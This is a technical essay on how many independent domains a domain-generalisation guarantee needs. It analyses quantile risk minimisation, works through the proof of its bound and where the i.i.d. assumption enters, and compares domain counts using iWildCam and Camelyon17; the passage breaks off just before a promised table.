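# How many independent domains a generalisation guarantee needs, and what known structure such as time can replace

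## Domains, risks and the distribution that domains are drawn from

In machine learning, domain generalisation is the problem of training a predictor on data from several sources so that it also works on sources that supplied no training data. A source might be a hospital, a country, a year or a camera. For example, ecologists leave motion-triggered cameras in the wild, use a classifier to identify the animals in the photographs, and want the classifier to keep working when they put up new cameras. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built a test of this from the iWildCam photographs for *WILDS*, a collection of ten benchmark datasets. Their version has 203,029 images from 323 cameras in several countries, with 182 possible labels, including "empty". They randomly assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to tuning and 48 to the final test.

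A standard image network had a macro F1 score of 47.0 on fresh photographs from the training cameras and 31.0 on those from the 48 new cameras. (Macro F1 has a maximum of 100 and gives rare and common species equal weight.) Newer models have narrowed the gap without closing it. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), the method that did best on new cameras scored 38.1 there and 49.6 on known ones. Koh and colleagues suspect that the network learns to associate particular species with particular locations, since cameras differ in light, angle, background, vegetation and the animals that pass. What can we infer from a model's scores on the 243 training cameras about its performance on the other 48, or on a camera not yet installed?

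### Two levels of sampling

A domain is one source of data with its own probability distribution over inputs and labels; many papers call it an environment. In iWildCam each camera is a domain. The risk of a predictor $f$ in domain $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big],$$

where $X^e$ is a photograph from camera $e$, $Y^e$ its correct label and $\ell$ the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. A finite batch of photographs only estimates it.

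Generalising from old cameras to new ones requires some assumption that connects them. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) assume that domains are drawn from a probability distribution $Q$, called the domain distribution or meta-distribution. For medical imaging, $Q$ might be a distribution over candidate hospitals. $Q$ does not have to be written down explicitly. For a fixed predictor, the risk in a domain drawn from $Q$ is a random number, and the distribution of that number is the predictor's risk distribution. The risk distribution is much easier to handle than $Q$ because it is over real numbers rather than all conceivable domains.

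The data are then drawn in two steps, first $m$ domains from $Q$ and then $n$ samples within each domain. The same structure also occurs well outside image recognition. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) gives the example of a study that samples classrooms in a city and then children within each classroom. The task is to predict the test score of a child from a classroom outside the sample.

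It is tempting to think that enough photographs per camera will make up for having few cameras. They won't, and a short calculation shows why. Take a predictor that somebody fixed in advance, and estimate its average risk over $Q$ from $m$ independent domains with $n$ independent samples in each. Write $\sigma_b^2$ for the variance of the risk between domains and $\sigma_w^2$ for the average variance of the loss within a domain. The variance of the estimate is

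$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mn}.$$

Raising $n$ shrinks only the second term. Suppose the error rate averages 0.3 across cameras with a standard deviation of 0.2, so $\sigma_w^2 = 0.17$. Ten cameras with 100 photographs each give a standard error of about 0.065. Taking a hundred times as many photographs with the same ten cameras lowers this to 0.063. Spreading the original thousand photographs over a hundred cameras instead, ten from each, lowers it to 0.024.

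Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, compared a classifier tuned to British wildlife with the French-led DeepFaune model on 20,212 images from a citizen-science project, scoring both on DeepFaune's coarser labels. DeepFaune was 2.6 percentage points more accurate. Resampling whole bursts of images gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 3.3 points for the difference. Resampling the people who contributed the images, which comes closer to resampling sites, widened the interval to −0.2 to 4.6 points. The images came from only 51 identified contributors, plus some sequences with no contributor on record. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) resamples whole camera sites where the data identify them, for the same reason.

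Fergus also trained on 4,270 image crops and then on ten times as many, and the macro F1 on the separately collected images rose only from 0.838 to 0.839 out of 1. This fits the argument but is weaker evidence for it, because Fergus did not control the number of sites and the starting model already contained a lot of information about European animals.

Theoretical guarantees show the same split. Eastwood and colleagues prove a bound with one error term that vanishes as $n$ grows and another that vanishes only as $m$ grows.

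### Average, worst-case and quantile risk

A risk distribution is a whole curve, and choosing between predictors requires a single number from it. The oldest choice is the average over domains:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim Q}\big[R^e(f)\big].$$

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, still define error as an average over a domain distribution. This average may suit an agency that runs all the cameras itself, because low error on some cameras offsets high error on others. But a single hospital does not benefit from low risk elsewhere. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, point out that a predictor with an average error of 0.25 could be perfect in three quarters of domains and always wrong in the rest.

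The worst-case goal goes to the other extreme and asks for the smallest possible maximum over the set $\mathcal{E}$ of all possible domains:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \; R^e(f).$$

Between them sits the quantile goal of Eastwood and colleagues. For a share $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the quantile risk is the lowest level that the predictor stays at or below in at least a share $\alpha$ of domains, and the goal is to make that level small:

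$$\min_f \; q_\alpha(f), \qquad q_\alpha(f) = \inf\big\{t : \Pr_{e \sim Q}\big(R^e(f) \le t\big) \ge \alpha\big\}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, this is the worst-case risk, except that it ignores domains with probability zero under $Q$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it is the median risk, which matches the average goal if the mean and median risk are equal for every predictor.

The table gives invented error rates for two predictors in ten domains. Suppose these are the only domains and $Q$ makes them equally likely.

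| Domain | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Average risk | 0.178 | 0.200 |
| Quantile risk, α = 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Quantile risk, α = 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Worst-case risk | 0.60 | 0.22 |

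A has the lower average risk, but B has the lower worst-case risk. The quantile goal favours A at $\alpha = 0.7$ and B at $\alpha = 0.9$, so choosing $\alpha$ means deciding how many failing domains to tolerate. If B's risk in domain 10 rises from 0.22 to 0.70, B becomes worse than A both on average and in the worst case. Yet B's 0.9-quantile stays at 0.22, still lower than A's, because quantile risk doesn't limit the risk in domains beyond the chosen share.

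The ranking of real predictors can also depend on how risk is summarised across domains. Eastwood and colleagues compared ordinary training on pooled photographs with invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every training domain. Across the 48 iWildCam test cameras, invariant risk minimisation had the higher average risk (1.53 against 1.31) and the higher worst-case risk (7.46 against 5.25), but the lower 0.9-quantile (2.36 against 2.73). These figures can exceed 1 because the loss is not an error rate. Only four or five of the 48 cameras lie above a 0.9-quantile, so the difference in quantiles could easily be noise.

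### Why nobody can guarantee the worst case

Minimising worst-case risk cannot help to choose a classifier without some restriction on which domains can exist. For any classifier $f$, there could be a domain of ordinary photographs in which the correct label always differs from the output of $f$, so the risk of $f$ there is 1. Every classifier therefore has the same worst-case risk of 1.

The difficulty also arises without such an absurd domain. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, study diagnostic tools that well-funded hospitals build and remote rural clinics then use. If all the observed populations are identical and the rural one differs markedly from them, the learner has little reason to expect that what it learns will carry over, however many populations it observes. *Rural Readiness* therefore sets a relative target. The learner must do about as well on the new domain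 as the worst predictor there among the candidates that do well on all the observed domains. If all those candidates fail on the new domain, the learner may fail too.

Another approach is to restrict the domains. Wang and colleagues, who call unrestricted domain generalisation infeasible, require every target domain to be sufficiently close to a common reference distribution. Eastwood and colleagues object that such restrictions are hard to justify and impossible to test when nobody knows why the domains differ.

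Assuming a $Q$ is a different kind of restriction, which requires old and new domains to turn up with the same frequencies but rules out no domain. This is still too weak for a worst-case guarantee. If one camera in a thousand under $Q$ is of a kind on which the model fails, a sample of 243 independent cameras contains none of that kind with probability $0.999^{243}$, or about 78%, and the training data then show no sign of the problem. A kind that makes up a tenth of all cameras would almost certainly appear in the sample. A guarantee for 90% of domains can therefore be possible when a guarantee for all of them is not.

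### The two halves of "i.i.d. domains"

The last calculation quietly used the assumption that the whole approach depends on, namely that training and test domains are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. In symbols, the joint probability of $m$ training domains and one new domain factorises:

$$P(e_1, \dots, e_m, e_{m+1}) = Q(e_1)\,Q(e_2)\cdots Q(e_{m+1}).$$

The same $Q$ in every factor is the identical-distribution half. The product form is the independence half. Either can fail while the other holds.

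Domains can be independent without being identically distributed, as when an agency picks its training sites independently and at random from forests, and later picks new sites in the same way from savanna. No choice of site influences any other, but adding more forest sites only makes the estimate of risk in forests more precise.

A benchmark with this problem is Camelyon17, in which a model has to spot tumour tissue in slides from five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its images looked the most distinctive. Ordinary training reached 84.9% accuracy on the hospital they kept for tuning and 70.3% on the test hospital, though part of that gap arises because they stopped training at the point that suited the tuning hospital best. (Picking the odd one out also involves comparing the hospitals with one another, so strictly speaking it disturbs independence a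 little as well.)

Domains sampled in groups can be identically distributed without being independent. Eastwood and colleagues mention that hospitals share funders and service providers. Suppose every scanner company supplies ten hospitals, and a researcher picks a company at random and collects data from all ten. Each sampled hospital, taken by itself, is drawn from the same distribution. But if the predictor works well on that company's scanners, its risk will be low at all ten hospitals, and those ten low risks will be hardly more informative about hospitals with other scanners than one would be.

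iWildCam is an instructive in-between case. Eastwood and colleagues wonder whether its 48 test cameras are i.i.d. draws from $Q$ at all, since test domains in WILDS tend to be harder. For Camelyon17 that worry is well founded. For iWildCam it looks misplaced, because Koh and colleagues assigned the cameras at random and expect the two sets to be about equally difficult. What a random split of a fixed list delivers, though, is slightly less than independence: a camera that has gone into the training set can no longer turn up in the test set.

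The shuffle does make the domains exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. I.i.d. domains are always exchangeable, but exchangeable domains need not be independent. The shuffle also covers only the 323 cameras on the list, so it guarantees nothing about a camera in a country where the archive has none.

Guarantees about new domains also come in two strengths. A marginal guarantee, like the one for the prediction intervals of Lee and colleagues, averages over the draw of both the training domains and the new domain. A training-conditional guarantee is stronger and applies to the particular training domains drawn: with, say, 95% confidence over the draw of training domains, the predictor does well in at least 90% of new ones. Dwork and colleagues use this form in their 2025 paper. The difference matters to anyone who trains only once. Suppose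 a procedure succeeds in 99% of new domains after half of all possible training draws, and in 81% after the other half. It meets a marginal target of 90%, but its user may be unable to tell which half their draw belongs to.

Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that the i.i.d. assumption rarely holds in practice. They first suggest collecting data in a way that makes it true. For example, one could choose 100 US hospitals at random, label their data, train with the desired $\alpha$, and deploy the model to all US hospitals, where it should succeed with probability of about $\alpha$. They admit that this could be expensive and slow, and that hospitals that open later could violate the assumption. For some kinds of domain it is impossible. If the domains are years, a random sample taken today cannot include 2035. But next year will probably resemble this year more than it resembles 1990, and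 treating years as i.i.d. ignores that knowledge. Their second suggestion, which they leave to future work, is to relax the assumption by using known dependencies between domains, such as those due to time. They do not work out what form that knowledge would have to take, which guarantee would still hold, or how many fewer domains would be needed.

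## How the quantile bound is proved and where it uses independence

We need to know what the i.i.d. assumption does in the existing guarantee before we can replace that assumption with knowledge about time. The guarantee is for Empirical Quantile Risk Minimization (EQRM), the algorithm Eastwood and colleagues use to put the quantile goal into practice.

### The algorithm

EQRM starts from a predictor with adjustable parameters $\theta$, often one that has already been through ordinary training, and repeats four steps:

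1. Average the loss over the samples of each training domain, which gives $m$ measured risks $\hat R^{e_1}(f), \dots, \hat R^{e_m}(f)$.
2. Fit a smooth distribution to these $m$ numbers.
3. Find the $\alpha$-quantile $q$ of that distribution.
4. Change $\theta$ slightly in the direction that lowers $q$.

The usual choice in step 2 is kernel density estimation, which replaces each risk with a small bell curve centred on it and averages the curves. The estimated share of domains with risk at most $t$ is then

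$$\hat F_f(t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \Phi\!\left(\frac{t - \hat R^{e_i}(f)}{h}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and the bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the bells. The default is $h = (4/3m)^{1/5}\,\hat\sigma$, with $\hat\sigma$ the standard deviation of the $m$ risks. No formula gives the quantile of such a mixture, so EQRM finds it by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

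Differentiating $\hat F_f(q) = \alpha$ with $h$ held constant shows what step 4 does:

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial \hat R^{e_i}} = \frac{\varphi\big((q - \hat R^{e_i})/h\big)}{\sum_j \varphi\big((q - \hat R^{e_j})/h\big)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. These weights add up to 1 and are largest for domains whose risk lies near $q$. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the update therefore works mostly on hard domains, though not only on the hardest. The bandwidth adds a second pressure, because it grows with the spread of the risks and a wider bandwidth raises a high quantile. This is easiest to see if a single normal distribution takes the place of the kernels, an option that the algorithm also allows. Then $q$ is simply the mean risk plus $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ standard deviations, or 1.28 standard deviations at $\alpha = 0.9$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 that multiplier grows without limit and forces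 the risks to become equal, which is the starting point of a separate theorem about recovering causal predictors.

On large datasets, each update uses a batch rather than the whole training set. For iWildCam, a batch held 32 photographs from eight cameras, so each step lowered a quantile computed from eight very noisy risks.

### What smoothing changes

Without smoothing, the estimate would be the empirical distribution function, the share of training domains with risk at most $t$. It gives zero probability to any risk above the largest one in training. Eastwood and colleagues smooth partly to avoid this, because the smoothed curve's tail extends past the largest training risk. How far it extends depends on the bandwidth rule, which is an assumption about the tail, not a finding from the data.

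With few domains, smoothing can change which predictor wins. Take predictors A and B from the invented ten-domain example above. The default bandwidth is 0.122 for A, whose error rates vary widely, and 0.010 for B, which gives these quantiles:

| α | A, unsmoothed | A, smoothed | B, unsmoothed | B, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
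| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The ten domains are the whole population, so A has the better true quantile at $\alpha = 0.7$, but smoothing makes B look better. A's three bad domains increase the bandwidth so much that its smoothed curve puts only 46% of domains at or below 0.12, when the true share is 70%. The error shrinks as $m$ grows, and the theorem includes a term for it.

### What the theorem states

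Write $F_f(t)$ for the true share of domains under $Q$ in which $f$ has risk at most $t$, and $\hat q_\alpha(f)$ for the quantile that EQRM computes. In the kernel case, Theorem D.1 of Eastwood and colleagues states that with probability at least

$$1 - \delta - 8\,\mathcal{N}\,e^{-m\epsilon^2/64}$$

over the training data, every predictor $f$ in the class under consideration satisfies

$$q_{\alpha - B - \epsilon}(f) \;\le\; \hat q_\alpha(f) + t_n.$$

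Here $t_n$ bounds the error from having only $n$ samples per domain, and $B$ is the smoothing bias, the largest vertical distance between the true curve and the average smoothed curve. We can choose the tolerance $\epsilon$ freely. The covering number $\mathcal{N}$ is the smallest number of curves needed for every possible estimated curve to be within $\epsilon/16$ of at least one of them. The general theorem also has a constant $L$ that limits how much the estimator can magnify changes in the empirical distribution function. The printed exponent contains $L$ where the proof gives $L^2$, but this makes no difference here because kernel smoothing has $L = 1$.

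Suppose $\alpha = 0.95$, $B = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.04$. The predictor then has risk at most $\hat q_{0.95} + t_n$ in at least 90% of new domains. This guarantee is training-conditional and holds for all predictors at once. It needs to hold for all of them because EQRM uses the same domains to pick its predictor and to estimate the quantile, and the chosen predictor tends to perform better on those domains than on new ones.

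In their main text, Eastwood and colleagues give a simplified version that bounds the absolute difference between $q_{\alpha-\epsilon}$ and $\hat q_\alpha$. The appendix proves only the upper bound on $q_{\alpha-\epsilon}$, which is the side that matters for a safety certificate. The other side is false in general. Suppose a predictor has risk 0 in 90% of domains and risk 1 in the rest, and $\alpha = 0.9$. The true quantile just below 0.9 is 0. But in roughly half of all training draws, however many domains they contain, more than a tenth of the domains have risk 1, so the unsmoothed estimate is 1.

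### The proof, step by step

Begin by pretending that the risk in each sampled domain is known exactly.

**Ghost sample.** Imagine a second set of $m$ domains drawn from $Q$, which nobody ever collects, and let $\hat F'_f$ be the curve computed from it. If $\hat F_f$ lies far from its expected value for some predictor, then $\hat F'_f$, which usually lies close to that same expected value, will probably lie far from $\hat F_f$. Hence

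$$\Pr\Big[\sup_{f,t}\big|\hat F_f(t) - \mathbb{E}\hat F_f(t)\big| > \epsilon\Big] \le 2\Pr\Big[\sup_{f}\|\hat F'_f - \hat F_f\|_\infty > \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\Big],$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest vertical distance between two curves. An unknown expectation has disappeared in favour of two finite samples.

The covering step replaces each of the two curves with the nearest curve on the list, which moves each by at most $\epsilon/16$. A union bound, which adds up failure probabilities, then limits the probability for the supremum over all predictors to at most $\mathcal{N}$ times the probability for the worst single predictor. Going back to the original curves moves each by at most $\epsilon/16$ again and leaves a gap of $\epsilon/4$.

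This step is the other reason for smoothing. Unsmoothed curves are step functions. If one predictor has risk 0.300 in every domain and another has 0.301, their curves differ by 1 between those two values, although the predictors are almost the same. A class in which the risk shared by all domains can be any number would therefore need an infinite list. After smoothing, a small change in the risks changes the curve only slightly, so a finite list is enough.

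Smoothing with $L = 1$ cannot increase the largest vertical distance between the two empirical distribution functions. So if the smoothed curves differ by more than $\epsilon/4$, the unsmoothed functions do too.

If those two functions differ by more than $\epsilon/4$, at least one of them is more than $\epsilon/8$ away from $F_f$. Each is equally likely to be that far away, so the probability of such a difference is at most twice the probability that the function from one sample is more than $\epsilon/8$ away from $F_f$.

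**The DKW inequality.** The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality bounds how far an empirical distribution function strays from the truth. For $m$ independent draws from one distribution,

$$\Pr\Big[\sup_t \big|\hat G_m(t) - G(t)\big| > \eta\Big] \le 2e^{-2m\eta^2},$$

where $G$ is the true distribution function and $\hat G_m$ the empirical one. Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, credit Massart with the leading constant 2, which is the best possible when $G$ is continuous. The bound does not depend on the shape of $G$, so it applies to any risk distribution. With $\eta = \epsilon/8$, the chain ends at $8\,\mathcal{N}e^{-m\epsilon^2/32}$. The printed theorem has 64 where this calculation gives 32, which is valid but twice as demanding.

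**Within-domain error.** The argument so far treats the risks as known, but in practice they are measured. The theorem assumes that within any one domain, the measured risks of all predictors are simultaneously accurate to within $t_n$, except with probability $\delta/m$. Adding these failure probabilities over the $m$ domains shows that the accuracy holds in every domain except with probability at most $\delta$. An error of at most $t_n$ in each risk shifts the estimated curve sideways by at most $t_n$, so it appears in the theorem as extra risk.

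**Smoothing bias.** The steps so far compare $\hat F_f$ with its expected value, which differs from $F_f$ by at most $B$. This is an error in the value of the distribution function, so the proof subtracts $B$ from the share of domains that the bound covers.

**From curves to quantiles.** At $t = \hat q_\alpha(f)$ the estimated curve has reached $\alpha$. The true curve must therefore have reached at least $\alpha - B - \epsilon$ at $t + t_n$, which is the theorem. (Some inequality signs in the last lines of the printed proof point the wrong way. This is harmless in the kernel case, where the argument controls deviations in both directions.)

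For kernels, Eastwood and colleagues go on to work out how fast the error shrinks when $n$ is unlimited. A narrow bandwidth gives little bias but needs a long list of curves, and a wide one does the reverse. If the true curves have smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of derivatives they have), the bias is of order $h^\beta$ and the logarithm of $\mathcal{N}$ is of order $1/h$. Balancing the two gives an error of order

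$$\left(\frac{\log m}{m}\right)^{\beta/(2\beta+1)}.$$

For $\beta = 1$ this expression, without its unknown constant, is 0.28 at $m = 243$ and 0.10 at $m = 10{,}000$. More smoothness helps only up to $\beta = 2$, because the analysis requires kernels with certain vanishing moments and the bell-shaped kernel in EQRM does not meet that condition for larger $\beta$. The analysis also assumes the same bandwidth $h$ for all predictors, whereas the default depends on each predictor's risks.

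### Where independence and identical distribution enter

| Step | Needs independent domains | Needs identically distributed domains |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost sample | Yes: the ghost curve must be independent of the real one and usually lie near its expected value | Yes: both curves must have the same expected value |
| Cover and union bound | No | No |
| From smoothed to unsmoothed | No | No |
| Back to one sample | No | Yes: both samples must be equally likely to stray |
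| DKW inequality | Yes: deviations in different domains must tend to cancel | Yes: every training risk must come from the same $F_f$ |
| Within-domain error | No, though samples within each domain must be independent | No: the assumption covers every possible domain |
| Smoothing bias | No | Yes: the average smoothed curve must come from $Q$ |
| Applying the result to a new domain | Yes: the training domains must carry no information about which domain comes next | Yes: the new domain must come from $Q$ |

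The proof uses independence mainly in the ghost sample and DKW steps, and in both it makes an average over $m$ domains concentrate at a known rate. If the domains were independent but came from different distributions, the empirical curve would still concentrate, but around the average of their curves rather than the curve for the next domain.

If the domains were identically distributed but dependent, the curve would still be right on average but could converge far more slowly. In the scanner example, each company supplies ten hospitals. If a predictor has the same risk at every hospital a company supplies, a hundred hospitals provide only ten independent draws. The DKW error at 95% confidence is then 0.43, compared with 0.14 for a hundred independent hospitals.

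The theorem can't be applied without the last row of the table, though that row isn't a step in the proof. If the domains are years and next year depends on this one, even a perfect estimate of $F_f$ would describe a typical year. The chance of failure next year, given what has just happened, could be higher or lower than the estimate implies.

### A gap in the union bound

The cover step has a problem that affects more than the constants. A union bound requires a list of possible failures fixed before the data are drawn. But the cover lists curves rather than predictors, and which predictors produce a given curve depends on the domains in the sample.

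A class that can memorise domains shows how this fails. Suppose that every camera leaves an identifying mark on its photographs and that no single camera has positive probability under $Q$. For each finite set $S$ of cameras, let the class contain a predictor that is always right on cameras in $S$ and always wrong on the rest. Every risk is 0 or 1, so only $m + 1$ unsmoothed curves are possible and $\mathcal{N}$ is at most $m + 1$. Each predictor's loss is constant within a camera, so one photograph measures its risk there exactly. The theorem's conditions hold, and for large $m$ it implies that no predictor's estimated quantile is far too low. But the predictor that has memorised the $m$ training cameras has an estimated quantile of 0 and a true quantile of 1 for every $m$. Smoothing does not help, because the same construction works when the risks are spread over a low band and a high band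 instead of being exactly 0 or 1.

Eastwood and colleagues thank Minsu Kim for catching an error in an earlier proof of the theorem, but the corrected proof still has this gap. The example is also plausible. Koh and colleagues suspect a link between species and locations in iWildCam networks, and such a link would be a mild form of the same thing.

The proof can be repaired by covering the predictors' risk functions, where the risk function of a predictor $f$ maps each domain to the risk of $f$ there. Two predictors then count as close only if their risks are close in every domain, including those outside the sample, so the cover no longer depends on which domains are drawn. Other work on uniform bounds also measures the class of functions directly. *A uniform Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality* (2023) studies when the DKW inequality holds simultaneously for all functions $h(X)$ in a class,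 which is the question here if $X$ is a domain and $h$ is a risk function. *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* (2022) proves bounds for whole loss distributions with an explicit term for the complexity of the predictor class. The memorising class is too complex to satisfy any such condition. In the terms of Dwork and colleagues, its domain shattering dimension is infinite, because for any finite set of domains it contains a predictor for every pattern of success and failure.

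### How many domains one fixed predictor needs

The counts are far smaller if somebody fixes the predictor before drawing the domains. The ghost sample, the cover and the smoothing all become unnecessary, and DKW alone gives the answer. Setting $2e^{-2m\eta^2} = 0.05$ and solving for $\eta$ gives

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2m}}.$$

An upper bound on risk needs only one direction of the inequality. In *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, Reeve (2024) proves that the one-sided probability is at most $e^{-2m\eta^2}$ for every $\eta$, without the restriction in Massart's version. This replaces $\ln 40$ with $\ln 20$. The last column shows the share of new domains guaranteed, at 95% confidence, to have risk below the measured 0.9-quantile.

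| Domains $m$ | Two-sided error | One-sided error | Share of domains below the measured 0.9-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.61 | at least 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.12 | at least 0.78 |
| 243 | 0.09 | 0.08 | at least 0.82 |

These errors are in the share of domains, not in the risk. With four domains, a nominal guarantee for 90% of domains becomes a guarantee for 29%.

DKW needs more domains than necessary when only one quantile matters, because it controls the whole curve at once. A simpler bound on the $\alpha$-quantile is the largest of the $m$ risks. It fails only if all $m$ domains have risks below the true $\alpha$-quantile, which has probability at most $\alpha^m$. That limit first drops below 5% at $m = 29$ for $\alpha = 0.9$ and at $m = 299$ for $\alpha = 0.99$. With one-sided DKW, the same guarantees for the largest risk would require 150 and 14,979 domains.

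The difference is so large because an empirical distribution function varies most near the median and least near its ends. At level $p$ the standard deviation of one domain's contribution is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 at the median, 0.3 at the 0.9-quantile and 0.1 at the 0.99-quantile. DKW uses the same margin at every level, so it must be wide enough for the median. Reeve also proves local versions of the inequality whose margin shrinks towards the ends.

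With more domains, the bound no longer has to be the largest risk. With 243 independent domains, an exact binomial calculation shows that the 17th largest risk is an upper bound on the 0.9-quantile at 95% confidence. The DKW inequality would give only the 6th largest, which is a looser bound.

### Why the uniform bound asks for so many more

The corresponding calculation for Theorem D.1 starts from the most generous case possible, with a covering number of 1, no smoothing bias, exact risks and the whole 5% failure probability available for the domain term. Then $8e^{-m\epsilon^2/64} \le 0.05$ requires

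$$m \ge \frac{64 \ln 160}{\epsilon^2}.$$

For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the condition requires 32,482 domains. With iWildCam's 243 training cameras, the smallest $\epsilon$ that satisfies it is 1.16. Since $\epsilon$ is a share of domains, a value above 1 gives no guarantee. With the exponent that the proof supports, the smallest $\epsilon$ is 0.82, so a measured 0.9-quantile would bound the risk in 8% of new domains.

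| Guarantee at 95% confidence | Domains needed |
|---|---|
| Largest risk bounds the 0.9-quantile, one fixed predictor | 29 |
| Largest risk bounds the 0.99-quantile, one fixed predictor | 299 |
| Whole risk distribution within 0.1, one fixed predictor | 185 |
| Whole risk distribution within 0.1, 1,000 fixed predictors at once | 530 |
| Theorem D.1 with ε = 0.1 and covering number 1, exponent from the proof | 16,241 |
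| Theorem D.1 with ε = 0.1 and covering number 1, exponent as printed | 32,482 |

The 176-fold gap between 185 and 32,482 comes from the method of proof, so 32,482 is not an estimate of how many domains EQRM needs. A covering number of 1 means that all predictors have practically the same curve, so requiring the bound to hold for all of them at once adds almost no difficulty. But each time the argument splits a deviation into parts, the part that DKW has to control gets smaller, and the required number of domains grows with the inverse square of that part. Wei and Dudley show that a DKW inequality for two samples of equal size holds with the constant 2 once each has at least 458 members. Using it to compare the real and ghost samples directly would reduce the required number of domains to about 7,000.

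The row for 1,000 predictors shows, in an easy case, how many more domains are needed for the bound to hold for all predictors at once. Applying DKW to each predictor and adding up the failure probabilities raises the number of domains only from 185 to 530. That number grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors, so each further tenfold increase in predictors adds about 115 domains.

But by this calculation, large models still need many domains. A predictor with just 100 parameters and ten possible settings for each has $10^{100}$ versions, which requires about 11,700 domains. A modern image network has millions of parameters. Many of its versions have nearly the same risk in every domain, so counting each one separately overstates the number of domains needed, but nobody has a short list of risk functions for such a network.

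EQRM can still estimate quantiles well. Eastwood and colleagues tested it on an artificial regression problem in which they knew $Q$. With 1,000 domains and 200,000 samples in each, training at a given $\alpha$ produced the lowest risk at the matching true quantile. The estimated quantiles became less accurate with fewer domains. They accept that their bound is tight only with many domains, but argue that with few domains $\alpha$ still controls how cautious the predictor is, though its meaning is less precise.

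### The cheaper route through held-out domains

Anyone who wants a certificate for one finished model can avoid most of these difficulties by training it on only some of the domains, with EQRM or any other method, then freezing it and measuring its risk on the rest. Because the model is fixed before this test, the size of the class searched in training does not matter, and 29 held-out domains are enough to bound the 0.9-quantile of its risk. Memorisation does not invalidate the bound either, because a model that has memorised its training domains will show high risk on the held-out ones.

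The certificate still holds when each domain's risk is estimated from a finite sample, if a margin is added for measurement error. Suppose the loss is an error rate and there are 36 held-out domains with 1,000 independent labelled samples each. The probability that none of the 36 has a true risk at or above the 0.9-quantile of true risk is at most $0.9^{36}$, or 2.3%. If at least one does, choose one using only the true risks. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, the probability that its measured error rate is more than 0.043 below its true one is at most 2.5%. These two probabilities sum to less than 5%, so the largest measured error rate plus 0.043 is an upper bound on the 0.9-quantile with at least 95% confidence.

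Using the held-out domains to choose between models weakens the result, but not by much. If the user chooses among 20 finished models and wants a valid certificate for whichever one they pick, the number of domains needed rises from 29 to 57.

The held-out route cannot make the certified risk low. On the 48 iWildCam test cameras, the model trained with EQRM at $\alpha = 0.9$ had a measured 0.9-quantile loss of 1.81 and a largest loss of 4.48. If we treat the cameras as independent draws and ignore measurement error within each, the second largest of the 48 losses is a valid upper bound on the 0.9-quantile at 95% confidence, but it could be much higher than 1.81. The held-out route also reduces the training data, because a hospital set aside for the certificate cannot be used for training. With only four or five domains in total, no split leaves enough for either training or certification.

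The held-out route still needs the i.i.d. assumption, because the failure probability $\alpha^m$ is a product of $m$ probabilities, and multiplying them requires independence. The probability that none of thirty independent hospitals falls in the worst tenth of the risk distribution is $0.9^{30}$, or 4%. If the thirty hospitals form fifteen independent pairs, and both hospitals in a pair always have the same risk, the probability is $0.9^{15}$, or 21%.

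## How many independent domains are necessary

Most of the 32,482 domains in the quantile theorem's count came from its method of proof. A better proof could reduce the number, but not below the minimum the problem requires. Finding that minimum requires a lower bound, which is a proof that every learning method fails with fewer domains. The minimum depends on what counts as success and on whether some predictor works in every domain. This section still assumes that domains are i.i.d.

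### When one predictor works everywhere

In their 2025 paper, Dwork and colleagues fix an error threshold $\tau$, for example 0.3. A domain is bad for a predictor if the predictor's error there exceeds $\tau$. The learner has to find a predictor for which at most a share $\gamma$ of domains under $Q$ is bad, which is the quantile goal with $\alpha = 1 - \gamma$. The key assumption is that the class contains a predictor, unknown to the learner, whose error is below $\tau$ by some margin in every domain.

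A simple case shows how much this assumption helps. Suppose the class contains $N$ predictors and the learner picks any one that is good in all $m$ training domains. A predictor that is bad in more than a fraction $\gamma$ of domains is good in all $m$ with probability at most $(1-\gamma)^m$, so the probability that any such predictor is good in all $m$ is at most $N(1-\gamma)^m$. The table compares the number of training domains that suffices under this bound, at 95% confidence, with the number that suffices to estimate every predictor's whole risk distribution to within $\gamma$ using the DKW inequality.

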